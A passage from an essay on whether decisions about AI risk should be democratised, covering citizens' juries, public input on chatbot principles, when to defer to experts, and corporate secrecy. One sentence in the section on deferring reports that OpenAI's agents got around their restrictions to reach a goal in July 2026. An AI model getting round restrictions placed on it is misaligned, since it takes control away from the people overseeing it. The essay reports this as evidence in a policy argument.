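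When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that the two of them had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish it, partly because people feared that funders would withdraw support. In a field that depends on a few donors, such fears can silence critics even if the donors say nothing. The forum's readers discussed the post at length, and their reactions were mixed rather than hostile. Some objected that the paper lumped together people with different views and left unclear what "democratising" would mean in practice.

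The complaint about lumping has merit, but it is not a reason to reject the proposal to separate the two kinds of study. Separating them would let a government accept an estimate of the danger without accepting anyone's philosophy of the far future.

Cremer and Kemp's case for democratising risk is strongest for decisions about how much danger to accept and which remedies to allow, where no training makes one person's answer better than another's. Nobody wants to settle factual questions, such as how caesium behaves in peat, by vote. Democratic decisions also exclude people who are not yet born, so a majority could leave them a risk that it would not accept for itself.

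Ordinary people have considered such questions in a few experiments. In Britain in 2019, two citizens' juries with 36 members in all spent several days considering whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain itself when it could not be both. Their answer depended on the use, which made it more discriminating than a general rule that AI must always explain itself. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice.

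Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the summit letter, convened a People's Panel on AI during the week of the British summit. Its 11 members followed public events around the summit. They asked that citizens have a central place in governing AI, in Britain and internationally, and that workers whose jobs would change get help. That same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own list, and the public version put more stress on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

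Groups this small can't speak for a country, and whoever picks the speakers and writes the questions has a lot of influence over the answers. None of the three was set up to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, and none had the power to bind anyone. Anthropic, for example, was free to ignore the 1,000 people it consulted about its chatbot. Still, the three groups undermine the excuse that the subject is too technical for the public.

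### When to defer

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between rival experts. He suggested looking at their past record, their interests, what other experts think, and how well each side answers the other's arguments. The past record is the hardest of these to use on AI danger. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of people worried about AI have been wrong almost without exception, because they expect politicians and executives to respond sensibly to argument. That is a fair criticism of their political forecasts, but some of their technical warnings have held up better. They said for years that a capable system given a goal might get around its restrictions to reach it, and OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026.

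A reader can therefore reasonably trust someone on one matter and doubt him on another. He can believe Coxon about what his colleagues say at work, rely on outside evaluators for what the models can do, and want biologists and military planners to examine any scenario in which everyone dies. Nobody needs to defer to any of them on whether a 10% or even a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable. Campaigners who treat these questions as one also risk damaging the credibility of the specialists they quote, which is one of Leicht's reasons for opposing a mass movement.

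Deferring to experts makes more sense when their claims are easier to check. Most people trust an airline pilot without understanding aerodynamics, because investigators study every crash and airlines lose customers if they ignore the findings. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so an outsider who defers to an expert on those systems is also trusting the company. Anthropic, for example, removed from a published assessment most of the material that METR had found most informative.

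Dixon proposes listening carefully to the insiders while independent, democratic institutions keep responsibility for evaluating and regulating AI. Those institutions would need technical staff paid by neither the companies nor the campaigners, and the legal power to see what the companies see. Chaggar wants to end similar secrecy for a different reason. Developers also cite commercial confidentiality when people ask how an algorithm reached a decision about them. A law that opened the records would help both a claimant who has lost her housing benefit and a regulator who fears a runaway model.
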